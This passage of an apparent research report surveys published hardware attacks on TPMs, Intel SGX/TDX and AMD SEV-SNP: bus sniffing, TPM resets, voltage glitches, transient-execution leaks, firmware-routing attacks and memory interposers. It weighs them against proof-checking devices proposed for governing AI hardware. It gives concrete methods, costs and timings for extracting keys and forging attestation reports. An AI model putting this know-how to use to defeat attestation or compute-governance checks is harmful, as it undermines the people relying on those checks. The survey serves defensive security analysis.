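A chip that uses leakage-resilient cryptography instead changes its key so often that an attacker cannot collect enough traces of any one key. In 2008 Dziembowski and Pietrzak designed a cipher that replaces part of its secret state at every step, and proved it secure as long as each step leaks no more than a fixed number of bits about the part of the state it uses.

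A laboratory would struggle to show that a power trace stays within that limit. Prouff and Rivain point out that a trace usually contains far more data than the secret state. A trace of a million one-byte samples holds eight million bits, whereas a typical key has 128. Most of those bits are noise or repetition, so the trace may still reveal very little about the key. Duc, Dziembowski and Faust also report that the assumption is hard to verify in practice.

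ISAP, a finalist in the US competition for lightweight ciphers, uses a practical version of the idea. For each message it derives a new key from the master key and a public number, taking in the number one bit at a time and scrambling its state after each bit. The usual attack on AES compares traces of the same key with many different inputs, but in ISAP each secret state is combined with only two possible inputs, 0 or 1. An attacker may still be able to make the device process the same message repeatedly and average the traces, so the chip must also withstand someone who tries to read a secret from one very clean trace. Signatures are harder to protect this way because ECDSA uses the same private key every time, and an attestation key normally stays the same for the life of the device.

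### Faults and needles

A proof of security against leakage covers attackers who only measure the chip, not those who also disturb its computation. A single fault in the masked AND can reveal a secret input. If an attacker uses a laser to flip *b*₁, *b* flips too, whatever its other shares are, so the output *ab* changes if *a* is 1 and stays the same if *a* is 0. The attacker learns *a* by checking whether the final result is still correct. Adding shares doesn't help, because flipping any one share of *b* still flips *b*. Detecting the error and withholding the result doesn't help either, because the attacker can infer from the missing result that *a* was 1.

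Masking protects only partly against needles, the attack the original theorem is about. It would have hindered the pay-TV pirates who combined needle recordings of a repeated transaction, because the shares change with every run. But the theorem covers only attackers who read at most *t* wires, and an attacker with an ion beam can also alter the circuit. If the attacker cuts off the random number generator so that every mask is 0, the last share is the secret itself. Shares also change only while the chip is running. A key in one-time-programmable memory keeps the same shares permanently, so someone who reads that memory with the power off, as IOActive did on the RP2350, can get all the shares.

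Combined-security proofs cover attackers who both listen to a circuit and interfere with it. *Private Circuits II* (Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2006) shows how to transform a circuit so that its secrets stay safe from an attacker who changes the values on wires anywhere in the circuit. The theorem guarantees secrecy, but a proof checker also needs to give the right answer, and a circuit can fail to do that without revealing anything.

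Later designs assume that the attacker can use only a certain number of needles and cause only a certain number of faults at once, and a program called VERICA can check small circuits against both. A simple approach stores several copies of each share and uses the majority value. With two shares and three copies, each secret bit needs six wires. If a laser flips one copy of *b*₁, the other two outvote it, and the output no longer depends on *a* in a way the attacker can see. The proof still assumes that one fault changes one copy, which was not true of Cullen's power cut on the RP2350.

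## Trusted platform modules: from Tarnovsky's probing to ten-dollar bus taps

Masking protects a key only while the key stays inside the chip. In many laptops, the trusted platform module (TPM) has to send the key for the encrypted disk to the main processor at every startup, because the processor does the decrypting. Reading the key as it leaves the TPM has turned out to be far cheaper than opening the chip.

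BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, relies on a procedure called measured boot. Before the computer runs each piece of start-up software, it hashes the software and sends the hash, known as a measurement, to the TPM. The TPM combines the measurements in a register that starts at zero:

new value = hash(old value, measurement).

Software can only add to the register, and only restarting the TPM clears it. To reach a particular value, a computer has to send the same measurements in the same order. BitLocker uses the TPM to seal the disk key, which means encrypting it so that only the same TPM can decrypt it, and only when its registers hold the values of a normal start. A thief who starts the laptop from a Linux USB stick produces different values and gets no key, while one who starts Windows normally gets only as far as the login screen.

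By default, the owner types nothing before Windows starts, but BitLocker can also require a PIN. The TPM then limits guessing to 32 wrong attempts, followed by one more every ten minutes, according to Microsoft's documentation. At that rate, trying every six-digit PIN would take 19 years.

A discrete TPM is a separate, usually certified chip on the motherboard, while a firmware TPM is a program that runs on a small security processor inside the main chip. The discrete TPM has stronger defences against needles and lasers, but anyone who opens the laptop can reach the wires that connect it to the main processor.

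### Six months with an ion beam

In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran the security consultancy Flylogic, told the Black Hat conference how he had opened an Infineon chip of the type used in TPMs. *Deconstructing a ‘Secure’ Processor* (2010), the slides for his talk, lists the obstacles an attacker should expect, including a protective mesh, encrypted memory and a clock that runs independently of external signals.

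Redmondmag's *Black Hat* (2010) describes how Tarnovsky got past them. He photographed sample chips layer by layer and overlaid the images in Photoshop to plan a route through an intact chip. He then used an ion beam to bridge wires in the mesh, so he could cut holes 3 micrometres wide without breaking the alarm circuit. Beneath the mesh, he placed needles on an unencrypted bus in the processor core. According to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*, he also had to avoid traps in the chip's software.

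The project took six months according to Redmondmag and CBS News, or about nine according to Wilson (2010), *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*. Tarnovsky bought chips in bulk for pennies each and went through many of them. Redmondmag reports that the reverse engineering would cost about $200,000 commercially, but that he could then get into another chip in six or seven hours. At the $350 an hour Wilson gives for microscope time, that time would cost at most about $2,450 per additional chip.

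Tarnovsky's attack scores about 29 on ENISA's current scale, plus up to three points for the chips he used up. Finding it took more than four months (6 points), an expert (5) and bespoke equipment (5). Repeating it would take up to a day (3), an expert (4) and the same equipment (6). The total is close to the 31 points AVA_VAN.5 requires and higher than EUCLEAK's 25.

Tarnovsky told Wilson that Infineon first called the attack impossible, then went quiet when he sent it video and code. The company later told CBS News that it had known during testing that such attacks were possible. Joerg Borchert, vice president of its chip card and security division, called the risk manageable because "you are just attacking one computer". The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the TPM standard, replied that it had never claimed a physical attack was impossible for someone with enough time, equipment, skill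 and money.

### Timing signatures over a network

TPMs also sign data, for example to attest to the software a computer is running or to identify a server. In *TPM-FAIL* (2019), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues extracted private signing keys from two TPMs by measuring how long each signature took, without having to open anything.

As with EUCLEAK, the weak point was the nonce, the secret random number behind each signature. Intel's firmware TPM processed the nonce four bits at a time and skipped any groups of zeros at the start, so signatures with short nonces finished sooner. About one nonce in 16 starts with four zeros. Each of these short nonces gives an attacker about four bits of information about the 256-bit private key, so the attack needs at least 64 of them. A technique called lattice reduction then searches for the private key that would make all those nonces short. With 78 short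 nonces, it found the key 92% of the time, and collecting that many took about 1,250 signatures and less than four minutes.

The other TPM was a discrete chip from STMicroelectronics that processed the nonce one bit at a time. Moghimi and colleagues recorded 40,000 signatures in about 80 minutes and recovered the key from the fastest 35.

For these measurements the attacker controlled the computer's operating system. An ordinary program without administrator rights needed about 18 minutes against the Intel TPM. Moghimi and colleagues also used another computer to attack a VPN server, which lets remote users into a private network. They could recover the key that proves the server's identity after about 44,000 login attempts, which would take a little over five hours. A single switch connected the two computers, so the attack would be harder over a busy or distant connection.

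The STMicroelectronics chip had a Common Criteria certificate based on requirements that explicitly cover timing attacks. Berk Sunar, one of the researchers, said in a statement from their university, WPI, "The certification has failed." Intel traced its flaw to an outdated version of its own cryptographic library and released an update in November 2019. STMicroelectronics produced a corrected chip, which withstood the researchers' attack.

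Updates cannot protect keys that have already leaked. *TPMScan* (2024), a survey of TPM 2.0 chips, found that some versions of Intel's firmware TPM produced signatures so flawed that nine of them reveal the private key without any timing measurements. Anyone who kept nine signatures from before an update can still compute the key. A proof-checking device that signs an approval for every valid proof would give attackers the same opportunity, because they could collect as many signatures as they needed by submitting harmless proofs.

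### Listening to the wires

SCRT's *Privilege escalation through TPM Sniffing when BitLocker PIN is enabled* (2024) reports that the connection between a discrete TPM and the processor is unencrypted and slow enough for cheap equipment to record. By default, BitLocker's disk key crosses this connection every time the computer starts.

Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* (2019) describes capturing the key with a programmable chip that cost about NZ$40. The blog errno.fr describes doing so with a logic analyser, which records digital signals, bought for under $100. The best-known demonstration came in 2024 from the YouTuber stacksmashing. It took 43 seconds and used a microcontroller board costing less than $10, according to Tom's Hardware's *BitLocker encryption broken in 43 seconds with sub-$10 Raspberry Pi Pico*.

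The 43 seconds don't include designing the tool, and the laptop was an easy target. Hackaday's *Beating BitLocker in 43 seconds* (2024) points out that it was ten years old and had an unused motherboard connector in just the right place. Intrinsec, a security company that has tried the method for clients, says it can take several hours and may damage the computer. But newer laptops are also vulnerable. Tom's Hardware's *BitLocker key sniffing is still possible on modern Windows 11 laptops* describes a successful tap on a much newer model from the same series and mentions published guides for seven modern laptops. NVISO's *Wake up and smell the BitLocker keys* (2024) used a Dell business laptop because its TPM connection was typical of corporate machines. Dell has responded to such research by saying that the techniques are not specific to its computers.

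Someone who taps the wires gets the same disk key that Tarnovsky could have read inside the chip after six months of work. The mesh and encrypted memory do not prevent this, because the TPM is working correctly when it sends the key over those wires, which the chip's certificate does not cover.

### Restarting the TPM alone

TPM 2.0, the current standard, includes encrypted sessions, which can hide the key from anyone listening to the wires. They don't stop an attack Bernhard Kauer discovered in 2004, in which the attacker restarts the TPM while the computer keeps running. In *Not Discrete Enough* (2025), Werling, Zahin and Seifert showed that this attack still works on a laptop and a desktop with Windows 11 and discrete Infineon TPMs.

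The attackers started each computer from their own copy of Linux, then briefly reset the TPM, which set its registers back to zero. Linux could read the log of what the computer had measured during start-up, so they sent most of those measurements to the TPM again. They had to change the one that identifies the certificate used to approve the start-up program, because Windows and Linux use different certificates. Microsoft publishes the Windows certificate, so they calculated the right measurement from it. The registers then held the values of a normal Windows start, and the TPM released the disk key.

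The attack took less than ten minutes with the computer and needed at most $5 of jumper wire. An encrypted session doesn't help, because the attacker's Linux can set one up with the TPM just as any other operating system can. A password on the computer's start-up settings might stop the attacker from starting Linux, but Werling and colleagues consider it a shallow defence because attackers can often reset it.

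Kauer had pointed out that resetting a TPM also breaks attestation, which matters more for proof-checking hardware than the loss of a disk key. If a device's checker reported its measurements to a separate TPM, the operator could run different software, reset the TPM and send it the genuine checker's measurements. The TPM would then sign a false report with its real key.

### Attacks on firmware TPMs

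A firmware TPM has no exposed connection to tap or separate chip to reset, but it can be attacked through the security processor that runs it. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) attacked AMD's firmware TPM with a voltage glitch that co-author Robert Buhren and others had presented earlier. The glitch let them run their own program on the security processor and extract a secret unique to that chip. They could then decrypt the TPM's entire state, which AMD stores on an ordinary memory chip on the motherboard.

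The parts cost about $195, more than half of it for spring-loaded test probes. With practice, Jacob and colleagues could attack a new computer in two to three hours. The chip's secret never changes, so attacking the same computer again takes about 15 minutes and no glitching. They note that an attacker could extract the secret before the laptop reaches its owner. The attack worked on two generations of AMD processors, and a software update cannot prevent it.

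An attacker with the TPM's state can ignore its limit on PIN guesses. BitLocker also encrypts the disk key with the PIN, using a deliberately slow calculation, so the attacker still has to guess the PIN. A graphics card can try about 1,000 PINs a second, so trying every six-digit PIN takes about 17 minutes. A PIN of ten random letters would take thousands of years. The Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll relied on the TPM alone to check the PIN, so the attacker didn't need to guess it.

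In *Hello Again* (November 2026), Werling, Prein and colleagues got around the guessing limit without reading the TPM's state. An attacker can copy the encrypted state from the motherboard's memory chip, make some guesses, and write the copy back, which restores the old count of wrong guesses. To prevent this, some memory chips contain a counter that should only go up, and the security processor rejects any copy with an out-of-date counter value.

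Seven of the nine computers that Werling and colleagues tested used a counter to reject a restored copy. The other two, both AMD desktops, had no such counter. The researchers defeated the counters in two of the seven, both laptops, with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and the memory chip. They built it around a $5 board with an RP2350, a microcontroller that Raspberry Pi had paid people to break. The AMD laptop never checked that the counter had gone up, so the interposer could block the command and report success. In the Intel laptop, a voltage glitch made the memory chip, from the Taiwanese company Winbond, leak the key that authenticates the counter, which let the interposer forge the counter's values.

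On the Intel laptop they could make 34 guesses a minute, enough to try every six-digit BitLocker PIN in 20 days instead of 19 years. Trying every eight-digit PIN would take six years. AMD acknowledged the report but did not commit to a fix, and Winbond was considering a new version of its chip. Microsoft rated the attack on the PIN that unlocks Windows as moderate, and agreed to raise that PIN's recommended minimum length from four digits to six.

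### What a PIN can and cannot do

| Attack | Type of TPM | Equipment | Without a PIN | With a six-digit PIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tapping the wires | Discrete | From under $10 | 43 seconds to several hours | Fails unless the attacker knows the PIN |
| Resetting the TPM | Discrete | $0–5 | Under 10 minutes | Fails |
| faulTPM | AMD firmware | About $195 | 2–3 hours | About 17 minutes more |
| Restoring old state | AMD or Intel firmware | Interposer with a $5 board | Not needed for guessing | Up to 20 days |

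Jacob and colleagues generally prefer discrete TPMs, while *Not Discrete Enough* recommends building the TPM into the processor. Whether the user must enter a PIN largely explains the difference. A firmware TPM is better when there is no PIN, because an attacker can defeat a discrete TPM with a piece of wire. If a PIN is required, the published attacks suggest that a discrete TPM is better, because it stores its count of wrong guesses inside the chip, where an attacker cannot reset it by restoring old memory contents.

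Neither type protects the key if the start-up software leaks it. In 2025 the security company Neodyme described one such flaw, bitpixie, which lets an attacker decrypt a BitLocker disk with only a network cable and a keyboard.

A PIN also doesn't protect against an attacker who knows it. SCRT showed that an employee who knows the PIN can tap the wires to capture the disk key, then use the key to gain administrator rights. The operator of a proof-checking device would be in the same position, since somebody has to type the PIN to start the machine.

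## Intel SGX and AMD SEV: protected memory broken by hostile software and voltage glitches

A cloud provider controls each server's BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine) and hypervisor (the program that divides it into virtual machines for different customers). Control of the hypervisor would normally let the provider read everything in a customer's memory. Intel and AMD offer trusted execution environments (TEEs) to customers who don't want to rely on the provider's honesty, so both companies treat the machine's owner as a potential attacker. They mainly try to stop attacks through software, and make few promises about an owner who opens the case.

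### How the processor keeps its owner out

Intel's SGX, introduced in 2015, lets a program put its sensitive part in an enclave. The processor checks every access to the enclave's memory, and an operating system that tries to read that memory gets a meaningless value. The processor also encrypts enclave data before sending it to the memory modules.

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's newer TDX protect whole virtual machines. According to an AMD white paper, each virtual machine can have its own encryption key, so a hypervisor that reads the machine's memory gets only encrypted bytes. Encryption doesn't stop the hypervisor from overwriting those bytes or restoring old ones. SEV-SNP therefore adds a table that records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page of memory and what that owner may do with it. The hardware checks this table when software or a device accesses memory.

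A small security processor on the same chip fills in the table, creates the virtual machines and signs their attestation reports. It runs only software that AMD has signed. In slides on attestation, AMD lists the BIOS, the hypervisor, device drivers and plug-in devices as untrusted.

Each Intel or AMD processor also holds a root secret, fixed at the factory. The processor combines this secret with the version number of its firmware to derive the keys that attestation depends on. The keys that encrypt memory are random and temporary.

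### Foreshadow

To save time, a processor carries out instructions before it has finished checking whether they should run. If the program was not allowed to read some value, the processor discards the results. But these instructions, known as transient instructions, may already have changed the contents of the cache, the small, fast memory next to each processor core.

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) used this to read data inside enclaves. The attacker controls the operating system, and therefore the page table, which translates a program's addresses into physical ones. The attacker marks one of the enclave's pages as absent, so reading it should fail. But if the data was in the cache, Intel's processors passed it to transient instructions without checking whether it belonged to an enclave.

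The transient instructions then have to get the value out before the processor discards it. They use the secret byte to pick one of 256 entries in the attacker's array. If the byte is 65, the processor loads entry 65 into the cache. The attacker times a read of every entry, finds that only entry 65 is quick to read, and moves on to the next byte.

The attack works even if the enclave's program has no bugs and isn't running. The operating system can make the processor reload an enclave page from storage, which leaves the decrypted contents in the cache.

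Van Bulck and colleagues also extracted the signing key from the enclave that Intel wrote to sign attestation reports. With that key they could sign reports for enclaves that did not exist. SGX used a group signature, which protects privacy by hiding which processor in a large group produced it. Verifiers could not tell the forged reports from genuine ones or trace them to the broken machine, so one extracted key gave them reason to doubt reports from every processor in the group.

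Intel released new microcode, the low-level program that tells a processor how to carry out its instructions, to clear the cache when the processor leaves an enclave. While investigating the flaw, Intel found that it could also let one ordinary virtual machine read another's data.

### Plundervolt and SGAxe

An operating system can lower a processor's voltage to save power. In *Plundervolt* (2019), Murdock, Oswald and colleagues lowered it while an enclave was computing, which made some multiplications and encryptions come out wrong. The RP2350 was attacked with the same kind of fault injection, but here it was done entirely in software, with no wiring. One faulty RSA signature was again enough to reveal the private key, and the team also recovered AES keys from faulty encryptions. Memory encryption didn't help, because the errors happened inside the processor.

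Intel's update disabled the voltage control and let attestation show whether it was disabled on a given machine. In *VoltPillager* (2021), Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues revived the attack by connecting a microcontroller costing about $30 to the motherboard and sending commands directly to the voltage regulator. Intel replied that SGX was not meant to resist attackers who open the case. That answer is reasonable for customers worried about hackers, but it doesn't help those who need protection from the machine's owner, who can open the case.

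SGAxe showed how hard transient execution flaws were to fix. By 2020 Intel had released patches that cleared certain buffers that hold data moving to and from the cache. After the processor had cleared one of these buffers, Van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues pushed enclave data out of the cache into it and sampled the data there. They extracted attestation keys from a computer that Intel's service still rated as fully trusted. Intel responded with more microcode and replaced the keys again.

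### Recovering after a key leaks

Replacing the keys works because these attacks extract keys derived from the processor's root secret, but not the root secret itself. A firmware update raises the version number, so the processor derives different keys, and verifiers stop accepting the old ones.

An attacker cannot calculate the new key from the old one because AMD's method uses hashes, which cannot be reversed. In simplified form, if version numbers go up to 255, the chip hashes its root secret 245 times for firmware version 10 and 244 times for version 11. Version 10's value can therefore be calculated by hashing version 11's once more, but not the other way round.

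Buhren, Jacob and colleagues showed in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) that an attacker with the root secret can derive the attestation key for every firmware version. They used a voltage glitch on AMD's security processor, which faulTPM later used on laptops, to obtain these keys on all three generations of AMD server processor then on sale.

The attack needs physical access to only one processor, which the attacker can buy. The extracted key can then sign a false report for a virtual machine running in a data centre that the attacker has never visited. AMD could not fix the start-up code with an update, because the code is in read-only memory. A verifier could reject that chip's key, but only after learning that someone had extracted it. Researchers have since obtained the root secret of AMD's third generation of server processors with software alone.

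New keys also can't protect data that has already leaked. Secret Network, a blockchain that hides the contents of its transactions, gave the same master key to every participating enclave. In *SGX.Fail* (2022), van Schaik, Seto and colleagues joined the network with a vulnerable processor that still passed attestation and extracted the master key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the network began.

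### The example key in AMD's microcode check

In 2025 Google's security researchers showed that they could write their own microcode for AMD processors. AMD signs its microcode updates, and each update includes the public key for checking the signature. The processor confirms that the key is AMD's by comparing the key's fingerprint with one stored in the chip.

AMD had calculated the fingerprint with CMAC, a function that is secure only if its key is secret. Every chip contained the same CMAC key, which was an example printed in an American standard. Anyone who knows the key can construct a different public key with the same fingerprint. The Google team found one that they could factorise, worked out the matching private key and signed their own updates. As a demonstration, they made the processor's random number generator always return 4.

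An attacker needs administrator rights on the host, which a cloud provider has. AMD rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10 and released corrected microcode. *Security Center*, the advisory list of server maker MiTAC Computing, says that some platforms also needed new SEV firmware to support attestation, which lets customers confirm remotely that the provider has installed the fix.

### Fabricked

AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips, joined by a network called the Infinity Fabric. The network sends each request either to main memory or to a device such as a graphics card. Devices vary between motherboards, so AMD lets the motherboard's BIOS set some of the routes, even though AMD treats the BIOS as untrusted. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) used these routes to break SEV-SNP.

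The security processor is supposed to lock the routes when the BIOS sends a request. Schlüter and colleagues changed the BIOS so that it never sent the request, and the security processor didn't check. When the security processor later wrote the ownership table, their routes diverted the writes away from main memory. Start-up finished without an error, and the table held contents set by the hypervisor.

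This removed all of the table's protection, because some of its entries cover the memory that holds the table and normally stop the hypervisor from changing it. Once the hypervisor controlled those entries, it could rewrite any of the others.

Schlüter and colleagues then turned on debugging for a virtual machine whose owner had forbidden it. A single bit in an encrypted page controls whether debugging is allowed. They could not choose what the page would decrypt to, but each time they changed the encrypted block, the bit had an even chance of decrypting to the value they needed. It took 1.97 attempts on average, and 1.59 milliseconds. The security processor would then decrypt the virtual machine's memory on request. The customer would not notice, because they had checked the attestation report before the change.

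To forge a report, the attackers started a harmless virtual machine and saved its encrypted measurement. They then copied it over the measurement of a malicious virtual machine, and the security processor signed a report describing the harmless one. The attack worked every time.

The researchers ran the experiments on their own server, with a motherboard that accepts modified firmware. They didn't try a commercial cloud, partly because of the risk of damaging the machine. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their maker, but SEV-SNP doesn't depend on that check, and large providers often have their own boards made.

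### Four more attacks on SEV-SNP

The Zurich researchers found three more ways to interfere with the security processor through the same network. They group the attacks under the name "interconnect corruption attacks", or XCA, on a shared website.

XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) works without a modified BIOS. Only the security processor may change certain settings, including those that keep devices out of a virtual machine's memory. The hypervisor rerouted ordinary memory writes by the security processor so that they landed on these settings. This let the hypervisor use the security processor's privileges to switch off the protection within 1 to 25 milliseconds.

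In XCA's *Staleus* (2026), the security processor's writes reach the right place in memory but are then overwritten. When a processor core has a newer copy of some data in its cache, the hardware normally makes sure that every other component sees the newer copy. The hypervisor could turn this off for the security processor. After the security processor wrote a protected value to memory, an old copy from a core's cache replaced it. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says the attack needs precise timing, but the researchers report that it always succeeded. The hypervisor controls much of the timing, which may explain the difference.

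Mior, which became public in November 2026, again diverts the writes that set up the ownership table, and the fix for Fabricked did not stop it. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, so they sent the writes to a graphics card, which could store the values and return them correctly while the real table stayed partly empty. All 1,000 attempts to turn on debugging succeeded, and a separate test produced forged attestation reports. XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only, although it needs a suitable device in the server.

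Skyfall, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, is closer to Foreshadow. AMD's processors predict where data is in the cache from a short hash of its address. *SKYFALL* explains that an attacker can choose an address with the same hash as someone else's data, and transient instructions then receive that data. The hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start after the processor has loaded part of the machine's saved state into the cache. The processor then skips its usual cleanup, so the hypervisor can read what is left.

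The team recovered a disk-encryption key this way, but they had changed the test machine's operating system to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a real attacker could use an existing tool to step through the virtual machine until the key appeared. Unlike Mior, Skyfall only reads data.

| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker got | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Operating system | Enclave data, attestation key | Microcode, new keys |
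| Plundervolt (2019) | Operating system | RSA and AES keys from enclaves | Voltage control disabled |
| SGAxe (2020) | Operating system | Attestation key | Microcode, new keys |
| Buhren's glitch (2021) | One processor in hand | Attestation keys for any firmware version | None for existing chips |
| Google's microcode flaw (2025) | Host administrator | Control of microcode | Microcode, some SEV firmware |
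| Fabricked (2026) | Hypervisor and BIOS | Read and write access, forged reports | Firmware, November–December 2025 |
| BreakFAST (2026) | Hypervisor | Read and write access, forged reports | Firmware, November–December 2025 |
| Staleus (2026) | Hypervisor | Read and write access | AMD advisory |
| Mior (2026) | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Read and write access, forged reports | SEV firmware in August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
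| Skyfall (2026) | Hypervisor | Register contents, including a disk key | Microcode in August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

(The dates for Fabricked and BreakFAST are for AMD's main server processors. Fixes for its embedded versions came later.)

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP in which the hypervisor changes a virtual machine's stack pointer, which a program uses to find where to resume after a subroutine finishes. The hypervisor does this from the other half of a processor core that it shares with the virtual machine. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* attributes the flaw to an undocumented setting that the hypervisor should not have been able to change, and lists fixes.

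### Who hears about the fix first

The cloud provider, which may be the attacker, has to install these patches. Schlüter and colleagues point out that providers must therefore learn of a flaw before the customers it endangers do. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists release dates for the main Fabricked fixes between 26 November and 15 December 2025, but AMD did not publish the advisory until 14 April 2026. A dishonest provider could have studied the new firmware for four months before its customers learned of the flaw.

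Customers can protect themselves afterwards by requiring a recent firmware version in the attestation report. For the EPYC 9005, the newest processor line in AMD's advisory, the SEV-SNP version should be at least 5. A provider running older firmware can use Fabricked to forge the measurement of a virtual machine's software, but cannot derive the signing key for the newer version.

This only works if customers know which version to demand. In September 2026 AMD (2026) removed the attestation values from its advisory on BreakFAST. On the EPYC 9005, the same firmware release fixes both BreakFAST and Fabricked, so customers can use the number in the Fabricked advisory, but they would have to compare the two advisories to find this out.

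AMD's severity scores are also a poor guide to what customers could lose. AMD gave Fabricked 5.9 out of 10, counting only damage to the integrity of virtual machines, although the researchers could also read all of the machines' memory. It gave one of the two BreakFAST flaws 8.5 because it thought the flaw might let an attacker run programs on the security processor.

### The end of SGX

Intel stopped including SGX in new consumer processors in 2021, which left newer PCs unable to play 4K Blu-ray discs because the discs' copy protection relied on SGX. In October 2026, Intel announced that it would phase out SGX altogether in favour of TDX.

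TDX is easier to adopt than SGX because a customer can move an existing virtual machine into it without dividing each program into protected and unprotected parts. But the protected area then includes a complete operating system, with millions of lines of code. An SGX enclave can be limited to little more than the proof checker, so SGX suited a proof checker better than TDX does.

There is less public evidence about TDX than about SEV-SNP. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to test Intel's defences against a malicious BIOS, but gave up because Intel doesn't document how those defences work. They turned to AMD because it publishes much of its firmware's source code. They report that Google's reviewers found no weakness in this part of TDX but complained about the missing specifications and code. AMD's longer list of failures this year is therefore partly a result of its openness, and is weak evidence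 of which design is safer.

TDX has one advantage over SEV-SNP in that it stops software from reading encrypted memory, though AMD now offers a similar option. This makes it harder to exploit a weakness the two systems share. Both turn the same data at the same address into the same encrypted bytes, so someone who can watch those bytes can tell when a value changes or returns. Wilke, in a doctoral dissertation, used such changes to work out secrets on SEV-SNP. But researchers have tracked which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine was using, and AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to that research, treats such side channels as the software developer's responsibility. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, have also forged TDX attestation reports with a device on the memory bus.

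### Bad design, or the price of sharing?

Foreshadow, SGAxe and Skyfall all require the attacker's software to share a cache with the victim's. Cloud computing is cheap because customers share processors, which get much of their speed from keeping recent data close by and starting work before they know it is needed. Makers can clear the cache more often or divide it up, but both slow the processor. So far they have mostly cleared the particular traces that researchers showed them. Skyfall exploited gaps in the fixes for flaws that AMD had disclosed in July 2025.

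The attacks on AMD's network seem to stem more from a design fault. AMD gave the security processor its own core and internal memory, but let it depend on routes and settings that the attacker could change. Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior each exploited a different consequence of that choice. An earlier attack, *RMPocalypse* (2025), broke every generation of SEV-SNP by corrupting the ownership table during start-up, so AMD already had warning that this step was vulnerable.

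Still, the size of the machine explains some of this. A server with a terabyte of memory has about 268 million pages, and at 16 bytes per page the ownership table takes up 4 gigabytes. The security processor's internal memory is far too small for that, so the table has to be in main memory, which the security processor reaches over the shared network. AMD could have locked the routes and checked them before relying on them, which is roughly what Schlüter and colleagues recommend. The example key in the microcode check was unrelated to size or sharing, and would have been just as serious a mistake in a bank card.

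A proof checker on its own chip, running no one else's software, would avoid attacks that depend on a shared cache or a hostile hypervisor. Such a checker could approve code for the graphics processors that Tegmark and Omohundro want to govern with proofs, but something inside each processor would still have to enforce the decision. That mechanism couldn't be isolated in the same way, because it would be part of a large chip whose memory routes, power settings and caches the operator's software helps to control.

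## Memory interposers: data-centre enclaves broken with parts costing from under €50 to about $1,000

Firmware updates fixed most of the software attacks on Intel and AMD servers, but no update can fix the weakness that researchers exploited in 2025 and 2026, which is in how these processors encrypt memory. The researchers put an interposer between a memory module and its slot to watch or alter the traffic. For DDR5, the type of memory in current servers, the parts cost between $159 and $1,000. Intel knowingly accepted the weakness when it moved SGX from PCs to large servers.

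### What Intel gave up to protect a terabyte

Encryption stops an attacker from reading memory, but the processor also has to check that it is reading back what it last wrote. This requires both integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the data, and freshness, meaning that nobody has replaced the latest version with an old one.

SGX on PCs provided both. Each small block of memory had a counter that went up with every write. The processor used the counter in both the encryption and a check value, so an old block no longer matched the current counter. An attacker might also put back the old counter, so a second, smaller layer of counters protected the first, a third protected the second, and so on. The top layer stayed inside the chip, where an interposer could not reach it.

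Intel explained why it removed the tree in a 2021 paper, later republished as *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025). According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel wanted to go from 512 megabytes of encrypted memory to 1 terabyte, which is 2,048 times as much. Each extra layer lets the tree cover eight times as much memory, so this would take four more layers. Each time the processor read from memory, it might have to make four more reads to check the counters. If eight counters fit in one block, the tree would also take up about a seventh as much memory as the data (1/8 + 1/64 + …), or some 146 gigabytes for a terabyte.

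Intel kept the encryption and dropped the tree, so each memory access is delayed only slightly. In a table comparing the two designs, Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the server version has no integrity or replay protection against hardware attackers. They add in a note that it keeps data confidential from someone who sees the ciphertext once, but not from someone who watches it change.

Intel also wanted programs written for SGX on a PC to run unchanged on a server, so a developer could lose the protection just by moving a program to a server. TDX and SEV-SNP don't provide freshness either.

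### How equal ciphertexts give away a secret

The servers' encryption mixes in each block's address, so the same value encrypts differently at different addresses. But it uses no counter, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes.

Suppose a program processes the secret number 10011011 two bits at a time. For each pair of bits, it copies one of four prepared values to the same place in memory. An attacker watching that place sees four ciphertexts, which might be 5C, E1, 5C and 07 (real ones are 16 bytes long). Only the first and third match, so the first and third pairs of bits must be equal, and the other two pairs must differ from them and from each other. Only 24 of the 256 possible numbers fit that pattern.

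Suppose the attacker has seen known values encrypted at that address, and so knows that 5C stands for 10, E1 for 01 and 07 for 11. They can then read the whole number without breaking the cipher or learning the encryption key.

Signature software often handles its nonce similarly, looking up a few bits at a time in a table. Chuang and colleagues matched the ciphertexts to the table's entries and recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signature. As with EUCLEAK, anyone who learns the nonce can calculate the private key. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this, because it only stops the secret from affecting how long the program takes and still writes values that depend on the secret.

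### Battering RAM and WireTap

The first two attacks, both from 2025, worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory. One of them, Battering RAM, came from a group at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Some of its members had helped develop BadRAM, a 2024 attack that made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker could use one to get around the protection on the other. SecurityWeek reports that the equipment for BadRAM cost $10. Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM with software.

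Battering RAM creates the same confusion with an interposer, which KU Leuven says cost less than €50. The interposer passes signals through unchanged while the server starts, so the start-up checks find nothing wrong. It then redirects some addresses, which lets the attacker copy encrypted data and put it back later.

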